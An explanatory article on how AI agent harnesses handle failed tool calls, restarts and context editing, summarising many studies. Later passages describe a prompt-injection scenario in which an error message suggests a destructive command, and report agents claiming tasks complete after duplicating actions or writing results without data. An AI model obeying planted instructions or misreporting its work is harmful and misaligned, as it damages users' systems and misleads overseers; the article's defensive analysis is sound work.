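The model matches the data almost exactly, but only because Yang chose p1 to make it match. An explanation in which failures have no effect on later attempts fits just as well. If the agent has a 93.7% chance per attempt of solving each task in 81.2% of the set, and no chance of solving the rest, it scores 0.812 × 0.937 = 0.761 on the first attempt and 0.812 × (1 − 0.063³) = 0.812 within three. Clean restarts would raise the score to 98.6% in Yang's model but leave it at 81.2% in this one.

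Verdent describes "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" but doesn't specify what stayed in the context, so it isn't clear whether the agent could see its failed attempts. Verdent compares the attempts to the way developers experiment and roll back their changes.

Yang also examined two agents that started each retry from a clean context. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have solved 86.7% within five. OpenHands solved 44.1% within five attempts, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some tasks being harder than others and treats this as a separate problem. But the gaps appeared with no failed attempt in the context, and they are about twice as large as Verdent's, though over five attempts instead of three. Differences in task difficulty could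 easily explain Verdent's gap too.

The model also assumes that ε1 is greater than ε0, and the advantage of restarting follows from that assumption, so the model does not show that restarting helps. Yang also derives a formula for the best number of steps per attempt, but the proof has a sign error: the second derivative is negative where it should be positive for the proof to work, so the calculation finds the worst point instead of the best. In the model, shorter attempts are more likely to succeed and leave room for more attempts, so the best number of steps is the smallest.

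### The tasks that are left after a failure

Researchers usually measure repeated attempts with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. To estimate it for one task, they run n attempts, count the c that succeed, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or 71%. A benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

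This average is lower than it would be if the agent's overall success rate applied to every task. The agent in the earlier example has a 90% chance on half of its tasks and 10% on the other half, so its pass@3 is 99.9% on the easy tasks and 27.1% on the hard ones, an average of 63.5%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would score 87.5%.

A clean restart therefore gives the agent the same chance of success it first had on the failed task. That chance is usually lower than its average across all tasks, because the tasks it fails are usually hard ones. Judging by USEagent's scores, four more fresh attempts solved about 24% of the tasks it had failed the first time, whereas they would have solved 80% if each attempt had succeeded at its average rate. Under greedy decoding, a restart may repeat the same failure token for token, as often happened in Gumaan's office tasks.

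The same effect complicates an earlier argument for restarting. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models write short programs and then revise the ones that failed, up to five times. They fitted a curve to how effective each round of debugging was:

E(t) = E0 e^(−λt)

Here t is the number of debugging attempts, E0 is the initial effectiveness, and λ is the decay rate. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts, which was about one and a half attempts for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B (λ = 0.47). Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

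This could mean that failed programs were accumulating in the context and misleading the models, but later attempts also face harder bugs because the easiest are fixed first. In Verma's tests of small coding models, the first two of eight retries produced about half of the total gain, and Verma found later retries a poor use of tokens whether or not the model could see its failed program. Returns can therefore diminish quickly even when the context contains no failed programs.

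Adnan and Kuhn also ran a more direct test. They gave nine models the same six attempts in total, but at some point deleted the conversation and started again from the original problem. They timed this fresh start for when a model's curve had fallen by either 50% or 80%. These are six of the results:

| Model | No fresh start | Fresh start after 50% decline | Fresh start after 80% decline |
|---|---|---|---|
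| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |

The later fresh start improved all nine models' scores, and the earlier one improved seven. Since the number of attempts was the same, this is better evidence for restarting than the decay curve is. But some of the gains are tiny (Devstral's best result is one extra problem out of 164), and the timing of the restarts came from curves fitted to the same problems.

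The weaker models in the table generally gained more, which agrees with Verma's results for six configurations of small coding models. A model that solved 20.1% of tasks on its first attempt lost 13.8 points when its retries included the failed program, while one that solved 70.9% lost only 1.9 points. If this trend continues, restarting will help less as models improve, at least for short programs.

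### Repairing a program or writing a new one

A failed program may need only one line changed, and writing it again from scratch risks new mistakes. *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (Jha, 2026) compared three ways to use 16 attempts on the same failed program. In the first, the model wrote a new program without seeing the old one. In the second, the harness removed the lines most likely to contain the bug, and the model filled the gap. The third was a placebo, in which the harness removed the same number of lines from elsewhere in the program.

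To find the suspicious lines, Jha used a standard score based on which tests run each line:

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

F is the number of failing tests, and f and p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the line. If two tests fail and both run a line, it scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1 when no passing tests run it and 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5 when six do.

The main comparison covered 177 failed programs by three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters:

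| What the model wrote | Successful attempts | Attempts that left the program unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A new program | 10.1% | 10.2% |
| The suspicious lines | 4.4% | 48.9% |
| Other lines (placebo) | 1.1% | 41.4% |

On 40 of the programs, only the fresh attempts found a solution, and on 3 only the repairs did. A fourth model, Mistral Small, did even worse at repair, succeeding in 0.6% of attempts compared with 11.9% for new programs. Gemma 4 was the exception. Its repairs did slightly better than its fresh attempts, though with only 34 programs that could be chance.

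In nearly half of the repair attempts, the model wrote back exactly the lines that the harness had removed. Jha compares this to the anchoring that Verma found, except that here the model is anchored by the surrounding code instead of an earlier draft. Widening the gap from one line, the typical size, to five almost eliminated the exact copies, but fresh attempts still did better. Repairs used only about 22 tokens each, compared with 371 for a new program, but 16 repair attempts solved only 6.8% of the tasks, fewer than a single fresh attempt did on average.

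The result applies to a narrow kind of repair. The model saw no error message and could change only the lines in the gap, while a coding agent can read the test output and edit anything. Jha also relied on extra tests that an agent wouldn't have in practice. With the ordinary tests alone, the harness could find suspicious lines in only 44 of 488 failed programs, too few for a clear result. Another 212 passed every ordinary test, so a harness that restarts only after a failed test would have accepted them, just as the agent in the shop example accepted "all tests passed".

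Even if the failed program isn't worth keeping, the agent may have learned something from it. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, tested this with a simulated robot arm. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs to lift and stack cubes. They collected 252 programs that had failed and allowed up to five retries for each, with the cubes returned to their original positions every time:

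| What the model received for each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| The task only | 68.3% |
| The task and advice chosen for the failure | 85.3% |
| The task and advice taken from other failures | 86.1% |
| The task and the same fixed advice every time | 86.1% |
| The failed program and advice, with a request to edit it | 21.4% |

The advice was a line or two, for example that the arm must grasp an object before lifting it. It helped considerably, but matching it to the failure made no detectable difference. On these tasks, the model benefited from general advice that it could have been given from the start. When Aphale and Singh put the advice in the first prompt and also slightly changed the instruction for writing the program, success on the first attempt rose from 19.3% to 36.9%.

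Advice can also be wrong for the task. In another test, the arm had to hold a nut by its rim, but the advice after a failed grasp was to hold objects at the center. The model recovered from 82.5% of failures with this advice and 97.5% without it.

Editing the failed program did far worse than any other approach. The model could see the program and was also told to revise it, so we can't tell which caused the poor results.

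### What a restart throws away

An agent that restarts loses its correct steps as well as its mistakes. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 536 failed runs in which several agents worked together on web tasks. Rerunning the whole task up to three times fixed 6.9% of the failures. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before each rerun fixed 4.3%.

Their own method checked for signs of trouble, such as an action that contradicted the plan. When it found one, the harness rebuilt the run up to that point from recorded results, added an instruction about the problem, and resumed the run. A single intervention of this kind fixed 20.1% of the failures, compared with 3.7% for returning to a random step without such an instruction.

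This is evidence against always starting from the beginning, but it doesn't show that keeping the earlier steps caused the improvement. Luan and colleagues didn't test a complete restart with the same instruction. When they replayed the runs from the points where people had located the errors, 71% of the runs had only two or three earlier steps to reuse. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the instruction.

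Their reruns also show that an agent can't count on repeating its successes. They reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed. The model ran at temperature 0, which should amount to greedy decoding, so sampling might have produced more variation.

Some reruns got the right answer for the wrong reason. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents never found the weather records. In one rerun, the agent admitted that it was relying on general historical patterns and answered 30%, which the benchmark accepted.

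### Removing only the agent's side

A less drastic option, assistant omission, keeps the user's messages and removes the model's replies. In February 2026, Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested it on real chatbot conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from either the full conversation or the shortened one, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

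Removing the earlier replies lowered quality only modestly. Replacing each with a one-sentence summary often worked at least as well as keeping the full text. One reason is that 36.4% of the users' later requests made sense without any of the earlier conversation.

A model's earlier replies can also cause errors in later ones. In one conversation, the user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model reused a setting from the UMAP code, which caused a bug. A language model checked 729 of GPT-5.2's replies and found problems of this kind in 14.3%.

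Huang and colleagues then regenerated 96 of the affected replies, with the model's earlier replies replaced by unrelated text of the same length. The problems disappeared in all 96, so length alone doesn't explain them. But the test somewhat overstates the harm done by the earlier replies, because some of the problems might have disappeared if the model had answered again with the same history.

Most of these conversations were very different from an agent's work, where the deleted messages may contain the only record of what a tool returned. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a study from November, compared several ways of editing the context, including on tau2-bench, where a customer service agent diagnoses phone problems with tools. The table shows the average score over three runs of 19 tasks:

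| What the agent saw | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| The conversation without its own messages | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A conversation rebuilt after problems (AC3) | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |

Without its own messages, the agent had no record of its diagnostic results, so it repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps. In this setting, a failed attempt can contain information worth keeping.

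The last row shows the study's own method, AC3. A separate model, the analyzer, writes a description of what the user wants based only on the user's messages, then compares the agent's work with it. If the analyzer finds a problem, the harness replaces the conversation with the description, the work the analyzer considers correct, and any tool results it has noted. On tau2-bench, AC3 scored 7 to 12 points lower than keeping the full conversation, though the difference could be due to chance.

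AC3 did better when the user's messages contained the whole task. In one test, a simulated user revealed each of 107 database questions in parts over several messages. GPT-5.4 mini answered 56.1% of them correctly with the full conversation, 69.2% with its own replies removed and 75.7% with AC3. On 100 programming problems, AC3 raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

The method was designed to keep the agent's good work and discard the bad, but it failed to do so. The researchers deleted passages from the model's replies one at a time and regenerated the answer to measure each passage's effect. Only 5 of the 66 passages they could trace through a reset survived, and none of those 5 had helped. The improvement therefore came from restating the task, not from selecting earlier work to keep.

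The errors that the analyzer was supposed to remove could also mislead it. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, a version that added the analyzer's findings to the conversation raised accuracy from 60% to 80%. When the analyzer could see the model's replies while it wrote the task description, accuracy fell to 40%. These figures come from single runs, but the same thing happened with programming problems. Telling the analyzer to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem, so the harness has to hide the replies from it.

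Compaction, the summarizing of long conversations, can also preserve past errors. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* tested a summarizer that was instructed to preserve the content faithfully. None of its 340 summaries pointed out an error in the model's replies. On the database questions, accuracy with these summaries was between 47.7% and 53.3%, no better than the 56.1% with the full conversation. A faithful summary keeps false conclusions along with true ones. In the shop example, it would probably include the conclusion that all the tests had passed but leave out the output that might have revealed the crash.

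### Clearing and compacting in coding agents

Coding agents give their users several ways to shorten or restart a session. Anthropic's *Using Claude Code*, a guide to managing sessions, distinguishes between continuing, rewinding, compacting and clearing. The documentation for Claude Code describes these commands:

| Command | Effect on the session |
|---|---|
| `/clear` | Empties the context |
| `/compact` | Replaces the conversation with a structured summary |
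| `/rewind` | Returns the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point, or summarizes part of the conversation |
| `/branch` | Tries another approach in a copy of the session and keeps the original |

Anthropic recommends using `/clear` between unrelated tasks, and also after the user has corrected the agent twice on the same issue without success. In the second case, it recommends writing a better prompt that includes what the failures revealed. Anthropic's documentation states that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but it includes no measurements. The advice also changes both the context and the prompt. In Aphale and Singh's robot tests, where the context was clean in both cases, better instructions alone raised recovery from 68.3% to 85.3%.

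Compaction also happens automatically when the context is nearly full. The summary is supposed to preserve code patterns, the state of files and important decisions, and users can specify what else to keep, such as the list of changed files. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then rereads up to five files. This refreshes the agent's view of those files but doesn't check the other statements in the summary. Huang and colleagues describe how other coding agents, including Codex and Cursor, clear or shorten old tool results.

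After a failed attempt, the partial summaries in `/rewind` may be more useful than ordinary compaction. A user can select the message where a debugging session began and summarize everything after it. This keeps the original instructions in full and reduces the failed edits to a short summary. Nobody seems to have compared this with a complete restart. The findings on faithful summaries suggest that the user should check the summary for false conclusions before continuing.

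Clearing the context doesn't undo the agent's changes to files. A user can restore both the code and the conversation with `/rewind`, but this reverses only changes the agent made with its file editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewinding can't undo changes made by commands in Bash, which Claude Code uses to run other software. If the agent in the shop example had changed the prices with a Bash command, rewinding would restore the earlier conversation but leave the changed prices in place.

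## Keeping the failure in view and explaining it

If a harness deletes a failed attempt, the agent may lose the evidence it needed to learn from the failure. Ji therefore recommends leaving failed actions in the context as evidence against similar ones. Leaving the transcript unedited also lets the provider reuse its stored computation.

Ji's agent, Manus, slightly varies the wording and format of actions and results to keep the transcript from becoming a uniform pattern, which the model might continue by imitating its own past actions. Later experiments have tested whether keeping the failure in the context helps.

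### When to retry, change the call or stop

The right response to a failed call depends on why it failed. Woo and colleagues distinguish four kinds of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Right next action |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | The server is temporarily unavailable (HTTP 503) | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | The agent left a required argument empty | Correct the argument and call again |
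| Unrecoverable | The service refuses access without a token the agent doesn't have (HTTP 403) | Stop and tell the user |
| Ambiguous | A file is missing | Depends on the situation |

An exact repeat is therefore sometimes correct. In Gumaan's office tasks, the failed calls were themselves wrong, so repeating one could never help. If a harness applied Gumaan's decoder ban to every failed call, it would also stop the agent from retrying a call that failed only because a server was briefly overloaded.

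*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark that includes permanent faults in tools that have substitutes. When a tool fails permanently, the agent should switch to another that does the same job, and stop only if there isn't one.

Retrying is safe only if a second call can do no harm. A timeout doesn't show whether the first request took effect, and *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* measured how often agents then repeat an action. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were told to perform every action exactly once. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when it had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, because they nearly always checked before retrying. The rate was 56% when the first request was still in progress and the check found nothing. In 90% of runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

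When the harness silently repeated calls after timeouts and server errors, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* found that duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs when every service accepted idempotency keys. Woo and colleagues advise harness builders to recommend a retry only for calls that just read data or have some protection against duplicates.

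### Five ways to present one failure

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support agent whether order 4471 has shipped. The agent calls `track_order(order_id=4471)`, and the tool returns an HTTP 503 error. Woo and colleagues compared five versions of the context the model could receive next.

In four of them, the harness adds a sentence of guidance for that kind of error. Here, it would add that the failure is temporary and the same call should work. In three of these four, the guidance comes in a longer note that first repeats the tool's name, its arguments and the error message.

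| Version | Failed call and error | What the harness adds |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Kept | Nothing |
| C1 | Kept | The guidance, at the end of the tool result |
| C2 | Removed | The note, at the end of the customer's question |
| C3 | Kept | The note, in a new user message after the error |
| C4 | Removed | The note, in a new user message after the question |

C2 and C4 remove only the record of the model making the call and the tool returning an error. The note still contains the call and the error, so neither is a clean restart.

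The guidance also includes instructions on what to do, so a high score with it shows that the model follows good advice, not that it can diagnose the failure unaided. But C2, C3 and C4 use the same note, so any difference between them must come from how the harness presents the note.

Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters across their studies. The first study gave eight of them 60 invented requests, each with a transient, a fixable and an unrecoverable error. It compared C0, C1, C2 and a version of C2 without the guidance. These are the rates at which two of the models chose the right next action:

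| Model and error | C0 | C1 | C2 without guidance | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, transient | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, transient | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, fixable | 23% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, unrecoverable | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With only the error message, Qwen3-8B seems to have given up after almost any failure, which is right for only one of the three kinds. With the note but no guidance, it called the tool again far more often, including in 40% of the cases where it should have stopped. Part of the improvement on transient errors may come from this general shift towards calling again. The shift can't explain the whole improvement, because fixing an argument requires the model to use information in the error message. When the note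 also included the guidance, the model took the right action every time.

### Models that need their own failure to stop

C2 had a serious flaw with one model, Llama-3.1-8B. After an unrecoverable error, the model never stopped at the first opportunity, and in 55 of 60 cases it kept calling the same tool until it ran out of turns. It did little better with the unmodified error, stopping in 2% of cases.

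Llama stopped in none of 60 cases even when Woo and colleagues strengthened the wording by adding "Do not call any tool again". It stopped far more often after failed calls of its own, in 41 of 60 cases after two failures and in 58 after three. It stopped in 59 cases after a single failed call followed by a new user message.

Gumaan found the reverse in much smaller models, where each additional copy of a failed call made the model more likely to repeat it. In Llama, earlier failures had the effect Ji would predict, although a single failure was rarely enough to produce it.

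The second study tested all 13 models with all five versions. Llama-3.1-8B stopped after 98% of unrecoverable errors under C3, which keeps the failed call and adds a new message. It never stopped under C2, which removes the failed call, or under C4, which removes the call but adds a new message. The message therefore wasn't sufficient without the failed call. Llama-3.3-70B already stopped in 95% of cases with the unmodified error, but removing the failed call under C2 reduced this to 2%. Under C3, it stopped in 100% of cases.

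The other models showed little difference. Over all three kinds of error, C3 beat C2 by 3.9 percentage points in the seven smaller models and 5.3 points in the six larger ones. Without Llama-3.1-8B, C3 trailed by 0.1 points in the smaller group, and without Llama-3.3-70B, it trailed by 0.2 points in the larger group. Qwen2.5-7B did 2.8 points worse with C3, and even Llama-3.1-8B repeated a call after a transient error less often with C3 (82%) than with C2 (100%).

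These conversations were short, so removing a failed call loses little. Woo and colleagues also inserted errors at 30 points in six real sessions with the coding agent Qwen Code. Qwen3.6-27B took the right action in 57.8% of cases with C3 and 45.6% with C2. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did so in 55.6% and 51.1%, a difference that could be chance. The difference for Qwen3.6-27B could also be chance if responses that mix the right call with others don't count as correct. Both models scored 34.4 percentage points higher with C3 than with the unmodified error, so explaining the failure mattered much more than keeping it.

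Woo and colleagues also calculated Gumaan's corrective gain for most of their models. It averaged 0.45 nats per token in the smaller group and 0.52 in the larger one, which means the record of a failure made each token of the failed call roughly 35% to 40% less likely. In Gumaan's six models, the record made each token more than twice as likely. Woo's result is the best direct evidence for Ji's claim, although the record still made a repeat more likely in about 12% of cases. It may also help explain why so few models retried after a transient error, since a model that avoids repeating failed calls will do so even when a retry is correct.

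Keeping the failure didn't save any computation at the next step. The engine processed a median of 171 new tokens with C3 and 94 with C2. In the real sessions, the medians were 1,081 and 965. The failed call was at the end of the transcript, so removing it left nearly all the stored computation usable. Any saving from keeping the failure would have to come in later steps, which Woo and colleagues did not measure.

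### Effects on whole tasks

In the first two studies, the researchers knew what kind of error each call had produced, but a real harness has to identify the error type. For their third study, Woo and colleagues built C3 into an inference engine, the software that runs the model, and wrote rules to detect and classify errors from their text.

They tested it on ToolMaze's simplest tasks, where a failed tool has no substitute. The table shows how many runs passed when a tool returned an explicit error:

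| Models | Fault | Without C3 | With C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | Transient | 2.7% | 28.3% |
| Three models, 7–8 billion parameters | Permanent | 48.3% | 51.0% |
| Two models, 32–70 billion parameters | Transient | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Two models, 32–70 billion parameters | Permanent | 51.0% | 62.0% |

The gain averaged 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones across both faults. The agent had to call the failed tool again and get the remaining steps right to pass with a transient fault. It only had to stop calling tools once it reached the broken one to pass with a permanent fault, so that score doesn't measure task completion.

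The rules gave the right guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. They gave the wrong guidance for 3.9%, always by treating a permanent error as temporary, and no guidance for the rest. When Woo and colleagues gave the agent guidance based on the exact fault, pass rates were another 16.8 and 18.5 points higher. They put this guidance in the tool result, where guidance had been less effective in the earlier studies. Knowing the cause of a failure therefore seems to matter more than choosing the best place to explain it. The software that runs the tool is usually better placed to identify the cause than an engine that has only the error text.

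C3 had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, the benchmark from Kraishan's study of explicit errors and silent faults. Scores on explicit errors fell by 1.1 points for the smaller models and rose by 0.5 for the larger ones. Guidance based on the exact fault did not help either. Loud/Quiet grades the final state of the environment after a task with several requests, and one better decision may not change that state. The rules also classed a missing tool as ambiguous, so the agent got no guidance for it.

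In a small test with Qwen Code, C3's explanations kept the agent from writing results without data. The agent, using either Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-32B, had to fetch data from a service, write a results file and run tests on it. When the service always refused access, the agent with C3 made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without C3, it wrote a results file in 5 of 12 runs, although it had no data. When the service failed only temporarily, C3 raised Qwen3-32B's successes from three runs in six to all six, but lowered Qwen3-8B's from three to two.

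C3 also creates a security risk because it copies the tool's error text into a user message. Models usually give user messages more authority than tool results, so a malicious error message could have more influence there. Woo and colleagues did not test this.

### Recovery messages and retry limits

Some coding agents already explain errors similarly. Bui reports that when a tool call fails, agents often apologize instead of trying to recover, because the error message doesn't explain what to do. OpenDev's harness therefore sorts errors into six categories, each with its own recovery template: permission errors, missing files, mismatched edits, syntax errors, rate limits and timeouts. The harness fills in the template with details such as the file path and places it just before the model's next turn.

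When an edit doesn't match the file, the template's message is that the file has changed and that the agent should reread it and try again with the current content. In the shop example, this message would probably have prevented the agent's second failed edit. It would have been wrong about the cause, since the file hadn't changed and the agent had misremembered the line, but rereading was still the right advice.

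OpenDev gives at most three such reminders for one series of errors. After that, the agent can move on or ask the user for help. Bui added limits because some earlier reminders appeared at every step, and the agent got stuck responding to them. A limit also reduces the harm from wrong guidance. If the harness mistakes a permanent error for a temporary one, the agent wastes a few calls but not the whole session.

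Bui found that specific advice was much more useful than a general instruction to try again, and that reminders worked noticeably better as user messages than as system messages. However, Bui describes the error templates as system messages. These observations all come from developing the software, not from controlled tests.

Adding advice to an unedited transcript has also worked well at Meta. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that periodically reviews a coding agent's transcript and adds corrections when it finds a problem. In sessions with a single intervention for tool-call failures, the agent stopped making the error 91.6% of the time, as judged by a language model. That figure probably overstates the system's effect, because some agents would have recovered without help, and sessions where the first correction failed were more likely to need a second, which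 excluded them from the group. Better evidence comes from a 15-day trial on half of the live traffic, in which the system reduced both tool-call failures and the number of times engineers had to step in.

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name that detects unproductive behavior, such as repeated actions, and gives the agent advice. The researchers stopped agents at 200 points where Sentry had detected such behavior, then continued each run both with and without its advice. Agents recovered in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without it. The final score was higher with advice in 74 pairs of runs, lower in 25 and the same in 101. Sentry itself judged whether agents had recovered, but human reviewers agreed with its judgments in 81.8% of the cases they checked.

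The timing of the advice also mattered. A separate method kept lessons from past tasks permanently in the context, and removing the lessons about failures raised the agent's average score on a simulated shopping site from 0.335 to 0.391. In one run, the agent had found a suitable product but followed its recovery lessons, kept comparing alternatives and never bought anything. Most of these tests used Qwen3.5-9B, and a stronger model may be better at ignoring advice that doesn't apply. Still, the results are a reason to explain a failure when it happens and then remove the explanation. Woo and colleagues' engine shows the note for only one step, after which the model sees only the original error.

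### Whether one recovery helps with the next

If agents learn from failures in their transcripts, an agent that has recovered from one error should handle the next better. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this improvement in 1,259 recorded runs of agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. They made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 without help, typically within two or three steps.

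After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, such as typing into the wrong field again, but only 47.5% of errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent may reuse what worked the first time.

The study is observational, so it can't show that the first recovery caused the second. An agent that can fix one misplaced entry can probably fix another, whether or not the first is still in its context. The same figures also suggest a limit to what agents learn, since the record of the first error and its fix didn't prevent the second error in any of the 200 same-type pairs.

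Agents completed 60.0% of runs when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easier tasks probably account for part of that difference. Duan and colleagues conclude that a harness should step in only when an agent is unlikely to recover alone, but they did not test any interventions.

### Keeping or removing the failure in the strongest models

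The case for keeping a failed call is strongest when the agent needs the record to recognize that further calls are pointless, as the Llama models did, or to remember that a request may already have gone through. The failed call may also contain information that the agent can't easily get again. The case for removing it is strongest for small models and for short programs that the model can rewrite from scratch. In other cases, briefly explaining the failure seems to matter more than whether the call is kept.

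It is less clear how far this applies to the strongest current models. Woo and colleagues tested only open models, always with greedy decoding. Zhu and colleagues tested several commercial models with sampling, and compared a standard prompt with one that warned of tool failures and described how to recover from them. The table shows how often two of the models completed ToolMaze tasks of all difficulty levels:

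| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | Claude Sonnet 4.6, with advice | Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, transient | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Silent, transient | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With advice, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well after a transient explicit error as it did with no fault (77.0%). It evidently could recover, but often didn't without being told to. The advice raised GPT-5.5's average over the four faults from 31.2% to 43.6%. Among the six open models in the study, those with ten times as many parameters had a task completion rate about 18 percentage points higher when the tools worked, but a fault recovery rate only about 5 points higher. Zhu and colleagues conclude that larger models won't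 automatically become good at recovery. However, their advice was in the prompt from the start, and they did not test removing the failed call.

The closest tests of removing failures from a commercial model's context also changed other things. In the customer service tasks, the removal deleted GPT-5.4's successful checks along with its failed ones, and the transcripts edited to hide a mistake from GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 gave a false record of what had happened. Nobody seems to have tested a current frontier model by giving it the same explanation of a failed call and varying only whether the call itself stayed in the context.

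## Treating tool output as untrusted

An agent can doubt that a tool result is true, and it can refuse to follow instructions in the result. These two kinds of distrust need different defenses. An agent with only one defense can still go wrong, because a single error message may contain both a false statement and a bad instruction.

### A false fact and a suggested command

Suppose the agent in the shop example runs the pricing tests and gets the error "Discount table not found. Run `create_discounts` to make one." The table exists, but the test tool looked in the wrong folder. The command would replace the shop's discounts with an empty table.

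An agent that ignores instructions in tool output won't run the command just because it appears in the message. But it may still believe that the table is missing, decide on its own to create one, and wipe out the discounts anyway. If it checked whether the table was missing, it would find the table and have no reason to run the command.

Suppose the table really is missing, and an attacker has replaced the suggestion in the message with a harmful command. If the agent checks and finds the table missing, it might then trust the command too. In this case, the shop is protected only if the agent refuses to follow instructions in tool output.

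A message can also contain a false claim of authority, such as that the owner has already approved a refund. An agent that takes orders only from the owner still has to check whether the owner approved it.

### Which messages can give orders

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) introduced the idea of ranking messages by authority. It compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. Operating systems solved that problem by giving programs different levels of privilege, and the paper proposed doing the same for messages. System messages rank above user messages, which rank above tool results. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one in the higher-ranked message.

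They trained GPT-3.5 on invented conflicts of this kind. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels, up from three or four in earlier published training methods.

Ranking instructions helps only when they conflict, and a suggestion in an error message often doesn't conflict with any other instruction. For example, the shop's owner never told the agent not to run `create_discounts`. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers such cases by giving tool results no authority, so the model should treat any instruction in them as information. The model's own earlier messages have no authority either, so the agent doesn't have to follow a plan it wrote before a failure.

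Under the *Model Spec*, quoted text has no authority in any message, including a user's. In Woo and colleagues' method, the harness copies a tool's error text into a user message, which creates a security risk. Putting that text in quotation marks might reduce the risk, because a model that followed the *Model Spec* would not follow instructions in it.

Coding agents couldn't work under an absolute ban on following instructions in tool output, because projects often keep legitimate instructions in files named README or AGENTS, which the agent reads through a tool. OpenAI therefore allows users to delegate authority to tool results, explicitly or implicitly. The model should follow instructions that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, ignore those unrelated to the task, and ask when an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects. It should trust an AGENTS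 file in the project folder more than a text file among the user's downloads, and it should not trust a random web page at all. Under these rules, the agent in the shop example should ask before running `create_discounts`.

That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an August 2026 revision but list no change to the authority of tool results. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its deployed models don't yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

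Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) covers both the authority and the truth of tool output. Like OpenAI, it treats instructions in a tool result, a document or a subagent's report as information, not commands. It leaves more to judgment on whether the output is true. Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more skeptical of unreliable websites. This advice is sensible, but it would not have helped the agent that read "all tests passed", because a test tool is the kind of program it allows Claude to trust.

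### How well models resist planted instructions

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads, so that the agent obeys someone other than its user. When the instructions arrive through a web page, an email or another tool result, the US standards agency NIST calls the attack agent hijacking or indirect prompt injection.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) organized the largest public test, a competition at the security company Gray Swan, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Attackers tried to hijack an agent without the user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

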